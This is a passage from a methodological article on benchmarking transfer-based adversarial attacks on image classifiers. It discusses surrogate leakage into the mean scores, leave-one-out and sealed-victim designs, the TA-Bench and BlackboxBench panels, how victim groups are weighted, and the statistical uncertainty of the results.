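| LGV | 58.8% | 44.4% | 41.5% |

Leaving out the four surrogates reverses the order of two pairs of attacks. SVRE falls just behind SMER, and CWA falls behind LGV. CWA leads LGV by 59.7% to 58.8% on the published mean but trails it by 43.2% to 44.4% on the other nine columns. Its published lead comes from the surrogates, where it averages 96.8% and LGV averages 91.3%.

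The comparison may be even more uneven, because LGV may not have used all four surrogates. The table's caption states that every attack did, but LGV, as Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) designed it, starts from a single pre-trained network. The version in torchattacks, a separate attack library, also takes only one.

The scores give some reason to doubt the caption. In the same table, the Ghost attack fooled ResNet-50 99.3% of the time but Inception-v3 only 51.6%. That is far too low for a surrogate, since the base method reached 99.5% on Inception-v3. LGV's 80.6% on Inception-v3 is less conclusive. An older table on the benchmark's project page, *TransferAttack*, lists LGV at 97.7% on ResNet-18 and 69.5% on ResNet-101, which suggests LGV's only surrogate in that test was ResNet-18.

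Only the code and settings behind the 2026 table would show which surrogates LGV used. If LGV used only ResNet-50, it came out ahead of CWA on the nine columns with one surrogate against CWA's four. The published mean would then compare LGV's transfer rates on VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 with CWA's white-box rates on the same models.

### The network behind NRP

LGV beats CWA in eight of the nine columns. The exception is NRP, where CWA scores 96.0% and LGV 67.2%, which suggests that the classifier behind NRP was one of the surrogates.

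Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020) released NRP, the purifier from *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, without a fixed classifier, so whoever runs the test chooses one. If the classifier $f$ is also a surrogate and the purifier $g$ leaves most of the perturbation in place, the result for $f(g(x))$ is close to a white-box result. Unless the defender adds random noise before cleaning the image, Naseer and colleagues claim protection only against attackers who don't know the classifier. Using the classifier as a surrogate violates this condition.

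Wang and colleagues list NRP in their evaluation settings without naming the network behind it, so the evidence is indirect. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, MI-FGSM failed to fool NRP on 41.5% of images. With all four surrogates, the base method failed on 6.2%, which is 85% fewer failures. In the other eight columns, adding the extra surrogates reduced failures by at most 56%.

CWA's results suggest the same thing. It does worse than the base method on seven of those eight columns and only half a point better on the other, the adversarially trained network. But on NRP it beats the base method, 96.0% to 93.8%. An attack that fits its surrogates closely but transfers poorly would produce this pattern if NRP's classifier were a surrogate.

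In the older table on the project page, however, the base ensemble fooled NRP only 56.1% of the time, so attacking several networks at once does not always defeat the purifier. The classifier behind NRP may have been different then, or may not have been a surrogate, but the test images and the surrogates also differed. Anyone who relies on the NRP column should look up its classifier in the evaluation code. Until the classifier is known, it is safer to leave the column out of the mean for ensemble attacks, which widens LGV's lead over CWA from 1.1 points to 4.9.

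An evaluator can measure this effect directly by sending the same purified images to a surrogate and to a classifier from an unrelated family. The same check applies to DiffPure and randomised smoothing.

### Leave-one-out testing

An early way to keep surrogates out of the average came from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They had five networks: ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. To test an ensemble attack on one of them, they made the images on the other four. Averaged over a panel $V$, this gives the score

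$$\mathrm{LOO}(a)=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V} T\big(a,\,V\setminus\{v\},\,v\big)$$

where $V\setminus\{v\}$ is the ensemble of all the networks except $v$. The score contains no white-box entries, and every network gets a turn as the victim. Dong and colleagues used the same idea for MI-FGSM when they attacked six of their seven networks and tested the images on the one left out.

Leaving a network out of the ensemble fails as a test if its close relatives remain. When Liu and colleagues left out ResNet-101, the attacker still had ResNet-50 and ResNet-152. The result measures how well an attacker with two ResNets does against a third, which is weak evidence of how well the attack would do against an unfamiliar architecture. Only VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no relative in the ensemble when they were left out.

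The single-surrogate results of Liu and colleagues seem to contradict this, since the ResNets were no better at fooling each other than VGG-16 was at fooling them. ResNet-50 correctly classified 17% of the images made on VGG-16, compared with 18% and 21% of those made on the other two ResNets. But the perturbations had a root-mean-square change of about 23 steps on the 0–255 scale, and a budget of 16/255 can't produce one above 16. When perturbations are this large, most images transfer to every network, which can hide the advantage of a related surrogate.

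The test by Dong and colleagues used the smaller budget and left out Inc-v3ens3, but kept its close relative Inc-v3ens4 among the surrogates. MI-FGSM's success rate rose from 15.1% with Inception-v3 alone to 37.6%. Some of the gain must come from using more surrogates and some probably comes from including Inc-v3ens4, but the test can't separate the two effects.

A stricter version would also omit the victim's relatives. Removing every Inception network from Dong and colleagues' panel would leave a single ResNet as the surrogate. Liu and colleagues' panel would lose two of its four surrogates whenever the victim was a ResNet. The attack would then be weaker both because there were fewer surrogates and because they resembled the victim less, so a fair comparison needs an ensemble of the same size that includes relatives.

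Leave-one-out testing also doesn't prevent tuning on the test victims. Every network is a victim in one round, so an author who changes the attack after seeing the results has used all of the networks to develop it.

### Tuning on the reported victims

Li and colleagues left the surrogate out of each average, but they chose part of their method using the same victims on which they reported results. They ran a grid search over combinations of image transformations and optimisers, using each of their ten networks in turn as the surrogate and the other nine as victims. The best combination adds uniform noise to the image, drops patches of the perturbation, and uses DI, TI and a variant of momentum. It reduced the victims' average accuracy to 42.42%. They recommend this combination as the common basis for testing other attacks, and they then evaluated those attacks on the same ten networks.

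This does little harm to a comparison in which all attacks start from the same combination, but it matters more for the claim that the combination is the best. The next two candidates, with other variants of momentum, reached 42.45% and 42.46%, so a slightly different panel could easily have changed the order. Adding Admix made the result 1.7 points worse, which is a larger difference but also needs confirming on other networks.

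Selection of this kind makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose that an author tries $m$ settings that are in truth equally good, and that the panel's mean for each setting differs from its true mean by a random error with standard deviation $\tau$. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best measured mean will exceed the true one on average by

$$\tau\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_m)\big]$$

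where each $Z_j$ is a standard normal variable. The expected maximum is about 1.54 for 10 settings and 2.51 for 100. With an invented $\tau$ of 2 points, the author would report an improvement of 3 points after trying 10 settings and 5 points after trying 100, even though none of the settings was better than the rest. In practice, similar settings have similar errors, so the excess would be smaller. Testing more images can't remove it entirely, because part of the error comes from the choice of victims.

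Even choosing the number of attack steps can leak information about the victim into attack development. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) found that the momentum attack MI transferred best at an intermediate step. To compare attacks at their best, the paper chose the stopping point for each image by leave-one-out validation over the images. This held out the image being tested, but still used the other images' results on the same target network. An attacker who had never seen the victim's outputs could not have chosen the stopping point this way, so the resulting rates describe an attack's potential more than its likely success.

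Dong and colleagues also chose TI's kernel size using five of the eight defences on which they reported results. The remedy in all these cases is to make the choice on victims that are not used for testing.

### Years of selection on the same victims

A panel can influence which attacks a field develops even if no author tunes on it. Suppose that many groups each design one attack and test it once on the Inception panel, and only attacks that beat the previous best get published. Publication then selects among the groups' attacks in the same way that tuning selects among the $m$ settings. Some published attacks will have succeeded because they happened to suit those seven networks, and later authors will build on them.

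Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is for transfer attacks, but image classification offers a partial comparison. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new test pictures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet after years of research on the old ones. Accuracy fell, but the order of the classifiers changed little, and the researchers did not attribute the fall to repeated use of the old test sets. This is only mildly reassuring about victim panels, because it is much easier to find a method that happens to suit the Inception panel's seven networks, most of them related, than one that suits the thousands of separate pictures in those test sets.

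Networks released after an attack provide a natural test, since the attack's designers could not have consulted them. MI-FGSM dates from 2017, and the four transformers in the 2026 benchmark from 2020 or later. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM scored almost twice as high as I-FGSM on each of them:

| Attack | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 7.5% | 11.7% | 14.4% | 15.7% |
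| MI-FGSM | 14.5% | 22.5% | 26.2% | 28.1% |

The advantage of momentum is therefore not specific to the Inception panel. To estimate the effect of selection across the field, a researcher could run attacks from successive years on the old panel and on newer networks of similar types. If the gains were consistently larger on the old panel, selection would be a likely cause.

### Development victims and sealed victims

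A stronger safeguard is to divide the victims before developing the attack. Designers may use the development victims as often as they like, but they leave the sealed victims alone until the end. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the networks into two groups, keeping close relatives and networks that share weights on the same side. Use only the development group for surrogates and development victims.
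2. Make every choice on the development victims, including the number of steps and the settings of the older attacks used for comparison.
3. Fix the code and the main score, make the final adversarial images from pictures not used in development, and save them as files.
4. Run all the attacks' images through the sealed victims once and report every result.

The development victims and the sealed test victims should include the same broad types of network. If all the development victims are CNNs and all the sealed ones are transformers, a drop in attack success in the final run could come from the change of architecture rather than from overfitting to the development victims. If the final run reveals a programming error, the author can correct it and report both runs.

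Splitting the pictures as well as the victims helps to locate the source of a drop. In this invented example, each entry is the new attack's lead over an older attack that received the same amount of tuning:

| Victims | Development pictures | New pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Development victims | 12 points | 11 points |
| Sealed victims | 7 points | 6 points |

Switching to new pictures reduced the attack's lead by one point, and switching to the sealed victims reduced it by five. The author should suspect that the settings suit the development victims, although the sealed victims may also be harder to fool, which can shrink a lead by itself. That second explanation is easier to check when the development and sealed sets each include enough victims of every type.

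Keeping test victims separate takes little extra computing because the final run only classifies images that the author would have made anyway. The larger drawback is statistical, because dividing 12 victims into two equal groups leaves only six for the final comparison, and related models among those six reduce their effective number further.

Readers also have to trust that the author did not test attacks on the sealed networks during development, since anyone can download those networks and test in private. Publishing a fingerprint of the image files before the final run would show that the author did not change them afterwards, but it would not reveal earlier tests. The networks stay sealed for only one paper, because later authors can see which methods did well on them.

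### Hidden evaluation servers

A third party can keep the victims secret on a server it runs, as the organisers of the NIPS 2017 competition did with the opposing entries in their final. Readers then don't have to trust authors not to look at the victims, but somebody has to pay for the hardware, maintain the victims and check submissions. Readers also can't tell how closely the hidden victims resemble the surrogates, and nobody else can repeat the test unless the organisers eventually publish the networks.

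A commercial service is a ready-made hidden victim. Liu and colleagues tested their adversarial images on Clarifai.com without knowing its model, training data or training method, and found that both untargeted and targeted images transferred. But Clarifai's labels differed greatly from ImageNet's, and such a test is hard to repeat because a company can replace its model at any time.

Entrants can tune an attack to a model they can't see if the server returns a score after each submission. Kurakin and colleagues distinguish attackers who can probe a victim from those who can't, and repeated scores let an entrant probe in a limited way. *Attack classification models with transferability*, one entrant's notes on a different competition, gives an example. In the first two rounds, perturbations with a limit on their Euclidean length scored higher than those with a cap on the change to each colour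 value. The online model in the second round seemed fairly robust, so the entrant enlarged the perturbation.

A server therefore needs a strict limit on submissions, and preferably a second set of victims that it uses only once. It could keep both sets secret, give entrants scores from the first during development, and publish results from the second at the end.

No transfer benchmark appears to combine development victims, sealed victims and a single final run. Li et al. and Wang et al. both name their victims and publish their code. This makes their results easier to check, but it also lets future authors tune on the same networks. Authors could reduce this problem without a server by publishing their adversarial images as well as code. Other researchers could then test the images on networks released later, as long as those networks don't reuse the weights of a surrogate or a development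 victim.

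## Proposed panels and how to build one

Saved images let other people add victims later, but an author still needs a panel for the first results, and several benchmarks offer one. Yu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each proposed a panel, and Li and colleagues included one in their benchmark, TA-Bench. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) also offers a panel, along with 30 transfer attacks and 29 attacks that query the victim. The table also includes the Inception panel for comparison.

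| Panel | Ordinary victims | Defended victims | Surrogates | Victims kept out of tuning | Summary score | Newest ordinary design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception panel | 4 CNNs | 3 | Each of the 4 CNNs in turn | None | Usually a plain mean | 2016 |
| Yu and colleagues | 4 CNNs, 7 transformers, 4 spiking, 3 dynamic | None | 7 of the 18 victims | None set aside | Three scores over all 18 | 2021 |
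| TA-Bench, core | 5 CNNs, 4 transformers, 1 MLP | None | Each of the 10 in turn | None | Mean accuracy, then its average, worst and best over surrogates | 2022 |
| TA-Bench, further victims | 7 CNNs, 8 transformers | 3, reported separately | The same 10 | All 15 ordinary victims | As above | 2023 |
| *BlackboxBench* | 12 CNNs, 2 transformers | 3 | 5 of the 17 victims | None set aside | Mean success rate over all 17 | 2022 |
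| Wang and colleagues | 4 CNNs, 4 transformers | 5 | ResNet-50 for most attacks | None set aside | Mean success rate over all 13 | 2021 |

The most recent benchmark, by Wang and colleagues in 2026, uses ordinary networks from 2021 or earlier, while TA-Bench already included designs from 2023. None of these panels contains a state-space network. Brau and colleagues also fixed a set of victims, including eight for ImageNet, but their set is for attacks that query the victim.

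### TA-Bench

TA-Bench implements more than 30 attacks. Its ten core networks are five CNNs (ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception-v3, EfficientNetV2-M and ConvNeXt-B), four transformers (ViT-B, DeiT-B, BEiT-B and Swin-B) and MLP-Mixer-B. In the main tests, Li and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet images, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 100 steps of 1/255. They used each core network in turn as the surrogate and the other nine as victims.

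Write $\mathrm{Acc}(a,s,v)$ for the accuracy of victim $v$ on images that attack $a$ made on surrogate $s$. The average accuracy for one surrogate is

$$\mathrm{AA}(a,s)=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{v\neq s}\mathrm{Acc}(a,s,v)$$

Three further scores summarise the ten surrogates:

$$\mathrm{AAA}(a)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{s}\mathrm{AA}(a,s),\qquad \mathrm{WAA}(a)=\max_s \mathrm{AA}(a,s),\qquad \mathrm{BAA}(a)=\min_s \mathrm{AA}(a,s)$$

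AAA is the average over surrogates. "Worst" and "best" are from the attacker's point of view, so WAA is the highest average accuracy and BAA is the lowest. All ten networks classified the clean images correctly, so subtracting an accuracy from 100% gives the transfer rate.

The best combination of image transformations and optimisers found in the search had an AAA of 42.42%, which is a mean transfer rate of 57.58%. The table compares that combination with plain I-FGSM for each surrogate. The victims in the last column are 15 other networks that Li and colleagues did not use for tuning.

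| Surrogate | I-FGSM, core victims | Combination, core victims | Combination, 15 further victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.79% | 35.70% | 52.38% |
| VGG-19 | 91.21% | 48.33% | 57.09% |
| Inception-v3 | 93.71% | 58.62% | 69.70% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 95.46% | 52.98% | 55.51% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.32% | 33.64% | 42.48% |
| ViT-B | 90.28% | 32.74% | 42.13% |
| DeiT-B | 90.28% | 36.58% | 48.85% |
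| BEiT-B | 89.56% | 33.72% | 42.27% |
| Swin-B | 94.81% | 45.24% | 48.68% |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 94.37% | 46.60% | 67.43% |
| Average (AAA) | 91.58% | 42.42% | 52.65% |

Li and colleagues conclude that transformers generally make better surrogates than traditional CNNs. With the combination, the four transformers average 37.1% on the core victims, compared with 45.9% for the five CNNs. With plain I-FGSM, the two groups are nearly equal, at 91.2% and 91.3%, and ResNet-50 is the best surrogate. The transformers' advantage therefore depends on the attack. It also doesn't extend to every transformer, since ConvNeXt-B and ResNet-50 both beat Swin-B by about ten points.

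Leaving the surrogate out of its own average also affects the comparison, because each surrogate is then scored on a slightly different set of victims. When Li and colleagues added SGM to the combination, AA was 28.80% with ViT-B as the surrogate and 31.97% with ResNet-50. But ViT-B, the hardest victim for ResNet-50, counts only in the ResNet-50 average. On the eight victims common to both, the figures are 28.6% and 29.9%, so the gap shrinks from 3.2 points to 1.3. ViT-B has a clearer advantage in consistency, since its images left victims with accuracies between 15.60% and 37.24%, compared with 2.72% to 48.32% for images from ResNet-50.

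The 15 further victims are the same for all ten surrogates, which removes this problem. On these victims, the transformers lead by 45.5% to 55.4%. However, some of that lead may come from resemblance, because the 15 include larger relatives of all four transformer surrogates (ViT-L, DeiT-L, BEiT-L and Swin V2-L).

The transformer attack SE, with DeiT-B as the surrogate, produced the lowest average accuracy on the core victims, 18.61%. LinBP on ConvNeXt-B followed at 18.81%. On the 15 further victims, LinBP reduced average accuracy to 30.81% and SE only to 36.42%. Li and colleagues ran SE with the settings from its original paper, so tuning does not explain why it weakened more than LinBP on the new victims.

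The further victims are useful because they can show that an improvement on the core panel doesn't extend to other networks, as happened with ILA++, a refinement of ILA. Li and colleagues chose the layer it attacks by testing on the core networks, and there it improved the combination's AAA from 42.42% to 41.50%. On the 15 others, it made AAA slightly worse, from 52.65% to 52.96%.

Training also matters for surrogates with the same architecture. With SE, the core victims' average accuracy was 35.93% when the surrogate was ViT-B, 18.61% when it was DeiT-B and 24.70% when it was BEiT-B, although all three share an architecture.

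Li and colleagues tested three adversarially trained victims separately. The combination left them 94.72% accurate, close to the 96.25% for plain I-FGSM. Two methods of preparing a ResNet-50 surrogate also ranked differently on these victims than on the core panel. MoreBayesian fine-tunes the surrogate to represent a range of plausible weights, while RFA uses an adversarially trained surrogate. MoreBayesian was more effective on the core panel, leaving victims 27.09% accurate compared with 43.00% for RFA. RFA was more effective on the adversarially trained victims, leaving them 86.37% accurate compared with 92.97% for MoreBayesian. A single average over both kinds of victim would hide this reversal.

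TA-Bench has 25 models according to the preprint's abstract, but 10 according to Li and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings. The count of 25 matches the ten core networks plus the 15 further victims, and the count of 10 matches the core alone. Neither includes the three robust networks. A paper that uses TA-Bench should therefore specify which victims it used.

### *BlackboxBench*

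The ImageNet panel of Zheng and colleagues is larger than TA-Bench's core but has a higher proportion of CNNs. Of its 14 ordinary victims, only ViT-B/16 and Swin-B are transformers, and four of the CNNs are ResNets or close variants. The other three victims are adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B. The tests use the 1,000 competition images and a budget of 0.03, which is slightly below 8/255.

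The main score averages over all 17 victims, including the surrogate. Most attacks use one surrogate, so one of the 17 results is white-box, but attacks that combine several models use five surrogates, all in the panel. The strongest pair of attacks, SIA with an ensemble, averages 78.5%. If it fooled its five surrogates on every image, its average on the other 12 victims would be about 69.5%.

*BlackboxBench* is more useful for deciding how to divide a panel into groups. Zheng and colleagues tested every pairing of 12 networks, three each from the ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin families. Transfer was always substantial within a family, but between families it did not follow the division into CNNs and transformers. ResNets were most vulnerable to images from ConvNeXt, another CNN, but many adversarial images also fooled both ConvNeXt and Swin, a transformer. Zheng and colleagues conclude that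 architectural similarity is an informative but unreliable predictor of transfer.

A proposed measure called adversarial divergence compares the perturbations that two networks produce for the same clean images. Pairs with lower divergence had higher transfer rates. Like gradient alignment, the measure could help an evaluator find near-duplicate models in a panel.

Whether two networks were trained the same way predicted transfer more consistently. Zheng and colleagues tested transfer between every pairing of ordinary and adversarially trained (robust) versions of ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B. With DI, the best surrogate for the robust ResNet-50, apart from itself, was the robust ConvNeXt-B, not the ordinary ResNet-50. Transfer was generally strong between networks trained the same way and weak otherwise, although the ordinary ResNet-50 was vulnerable to adversarial images made on any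 of the six networks.

They explain this by spatial frequency, which is how quickly a pattern changes across the picture. The robust networks were most sensitive to frequencies that the ordinary ones largely ignored, so a perturbation designed for one kind would have little effect on the other. Results from three architectures are only suggestive, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* and *Defense That Attacks* also found strong transfer between robust networks of different designs. Evaluators therefore have good reason to separate victims by training as well as by architecture.

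### From a claim to a panel

No single panel suits every claim, so an author has to decide on the claim before choosing victim models. For example, the claim might be that attack A fools undefended ImageNet classifiers more often than attack B when the attacker does not know the victim's design.

The author then defines the population of victims that the claim covers. One workable rule is to include every ordinarily trained network that timm offers on a stated date, provided it uses ImageNet's 1,000 labels and has a clean accuracy of at least 78%. This excludes adversarially trained networks, because the claim is about undefended ones, and private models, which outsiders can't sample. It also excludes many small networks made for phones, so an author interested in phones would need a different rule.

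The next step is to divide the population into groups of models that tend to respond alike. It is better to base these groups on measured similarity, such as the clusters of Hwang and colleagues, because model names are a poor guide. Networks trained on captions or masked images before any ImageNet labels can form another group, since their training differs from that of the rest.

The researcher picks at least two exact weight files from each group for testing and others for development. With only one test network per group, nobody could tell whether it was unusual. The researcher sets aside the test victims before designing the attack.

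The following panel is an illustration, not a recommended standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The surrogates are ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Inception-v4, PiT-B, DeiT-S and BEiT-B serve as development victims, one for each group. The eight sealed victims are:

| Group | Test victim | Checkpoint in timm | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional CNNs | RegNetX-320 | `regnetx_320.pycls_in1k` | Falls in a different cluster from ResNet-50 |
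| Conventional CNNs | EfficientNetV2-M | `tf_efficientnetv2_m.in1k` | Much harder to fool than VGG-19 in TA-Bench |
| ConvNeXt and Swin type | ConvNeXt-B | `convnext_base.fb_in1k` | A CNN that shares many adversarial images with Swin |
| ConvNeXt and Swin type | Swin-B | `swin_base_patch4_window7_224.ms_in1k` | A transformer that merges patches in stages |
| Constant grid of patches | ConViT-B | `convit_base.fb_in1k` | Hard to fool from CNN surrogates |
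| Constant grid of patches | ResMLP-S24 | `resmlp_24_224.fb_in1k` | Has no attention but clusters with ViT-S/16 |
| Pre-trained without class labels | CLIP ViT-B/16 | `vit_base_patch16_clip_224.openai_ft_in1k` | Learned from captions before fine-tuning |
| Pre-trained without class labels | ConvNeXt V2-B | `convnextv2_base.fcmae_ft_in1k` | Learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures |

In this panel, ConvNeXt V2-B is related to ConvNeXt-B in another group, so the four groups are not fully independent. The CLIP network has the same architecture as one of the surrogates, although it was trained differently. The author should repeat the main comparison without ConvNeXt V2-B and the CLIP network and report any change in the ranking.

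Defended victims belong in a separate block. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* used four robust classifiers that would suit this block: a ResNet-50 from 2020, a ViT-B and a Swin-B from 2022, and a ConvNeXt-B from 2025. If the paper's claim is only about robust models, the nine victims used by Djilani and colleagues would be a better starting point. The Inception panel can form a third block, so that the results can still be compared with earlier ones.

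Adding a victim takes much less computation than adding a surrogate, because it requires only forward passes (ordinary classifications), whereas each new surrogate means running every attack again. For a single attack, TA-Bench's ten surrogates require $10\times5{,}000\times100=5$ million gradient computations, while testing the finished images on nine victims takes 450,000 classifications. An author with limited computing power should therefore cut surrogates or steps before cutting victims. Setting up each victim's pre-processing correctly may be more of a burden than the computation.

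### Weighting the groups

For attack $a$ and surrogate $s$, the main score can be the average of the group averages:

$$M_G(a,s)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\frac{1}{|V_g|}\sum_{v\in V_g}T(a,s,v)$$

Here $G$ is the set of groups and $V_g$ is the set of victims in group $g$. Adding a third conventional CNN would change that group's average but leave its weight at one quarter. Equal weights are a convention, not an estimate of how often people use each type of network. A group that the claim does not cover should not be in the panel.

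Any weights are partly arbitrary, so an author should check whether the ranking depends on them. BIA and CDA, two attacks in TA-Bench, are a useful test case. Both train a network to produce perturbations and used the same ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The transfer rates below come from the published accuracies on the ten core victims.

| Group | BIA | CDA | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception-v3, EfficientNetV2-M | 61.49% | 49.36% | BIA by 12.1 points |
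| ConvNeXt-B, Swin-B | 10.55% | 20.53% | CDA by 10.0 points |
| ViT-B, DeiT-B, BEiT-B | 9.25% | 14.18% | CDA by 4.9 points |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 22.80% | 19.38% | BIA by 3.4 points |

Several defensible weightings give different answers:

| Weighting | Leader |
|---|---|
| All ten victims equally | BIA by 1.7 points |
| CNNs, transformers and the MLP equally | BIA by 1.7 points |
| The four groups above equally | BIA by 0.2 points |
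| The same groups without MLP-Mixer-B | CDA by 0.9 points |
| Only the seven designs from 2020 or later | CDA by 4.0 points |

BIA is stronger against conventional CNNs and CDA is stronger against ConvNeXt and the transformers, so neither is better overall. When the groups have equal weight, MLP-Mixer-B alone determines which attack ranks higher, which is why a group with only one model is risky. The combination from TA-Bench, run on the same ResNet-152, beats both attacks on all ten victims, so it would rank first under any weighting.

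The paper should publish the full transfer matrix for each surrogate so that readers can apply their own weights. Besides the main score, it should report the average for the weakest group, where the attack succeeds least often. For both BIA and CDA, that is the group with ViT-B, on which CDA has the higher success rate. This average is safer to use than the result for the weakest victim, because one odd weight file affects it less. But with only two or three victims in a group, the lowest average may still be low partly by chance.

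A panel also ages, so it needs a date and a version number. If its maintainers replace two victims in 2028 and run a few standard attacks on both versions, readers can see whether a change in scores comes from new attacks or new victims. The maintainers should keep the old version available under its own number, because otherwise published scores would be impossible to reproduce.

### How uncertain a panel's result is

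Testing a limited number of pictures adds some error to each transfer rate. If the true rate is $p$ and the test uses $n$ independent pictures, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a measured rate of 50% is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 pictures and 0.7 with 5,000. Zheng and colleagues tested how much the choice of pictures matters by drawing five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each with one picture per class. The average results varied little, and the attacks' ranking stayed consistent.

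When two attacks use the same pictures, the error in their difference is often smaller than two separate standard errors suggest. Let $b$ be the share of pictures that only attack A turns into successes and $c$ the share for which only attack B succeeds. The standard error of A's lead is then

$$\mathrm{SE}(b-c)=\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If A alone succeeds on 80 of 1,000 pictures and B alone on 50, A leads by 3 percentage points with a standard error of 1.1 points. If both success rates are near 50%, treating them as independent would double the standard error to 2.2 points. The first calculation requires the result for each picture, which is another reason to publish those results along with the averages.

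The choice of victims usually matters much more than the choice of images. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, for example, GRA's success rates on VGG-16 and ViT differ by 38 percentage points.

An author can estimate this uncertainty by resampling the victims in groups:

1. Calculate one attack's average lead over the other in each group.
2. Draw as many groups as the panel contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
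3. Average the leads of the groups drawn.
4. Repeat many times and see how widely the averages vary.

Resampling whole groups keeps related victims together. Resampling victims one by one would treat ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B as three independent pieces of evidence. An author with per-image results can also resample the images in each round, using the same images for both attacks and all victims.

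BIA and CDA have four groups, so there are only $4^4=256$ possible draws and no need for random sampling. BIA leads in 140 of them and CDA in 116, almost an even split. The combination beats BIA in all 256.

BIA's leads over CDA in the same four groups are 12.1, −10.0, −4.9 and 3.4 points, where a minus sign means CDA is ahead. Their standard deviation $s$ is 9.7 points, so the standard error of their average is $s/\sqrt{4}=4.9$ points. With so few groups, a conventional 95% interval for BIA's average lead of 0.2 points runs from about −15 to +16. This interval assumes that the groups are a random sample from a wider population and that their leads follow a normal distribution. Neither is true here, since Li and colleagues chose popular networks, so the interval shows only roughly how large the uncertainty is.

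A small panel provides weak evidence even when all its groups agree. If two attacks were equally likely to lead in any group, one of them would lead in all four groups with probability $2\times(1/2)^4=12.5\%$. It takes six independent groups to bring that probability below 5%. If attack A leads in all four groups, the data are still compatible with B leading in as many as 53% of similar groups at the 95% level, since $1-0.05^{1/4}\approx0.53$. If A leads in all of eight groups, the limit is 31%.

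The illustrative panel could therefore reveal a large, consistent difference between two attacks, or show that their order depends on the type of victim. It could not settle a difference of one or two points unless one attack's lead was nearly the same in every group. With two victims per group, it would also give only a rough idea of how much victims within a group differ. Resampling could not extend its results to designs missing from the panel or to commercial models trained on private images.
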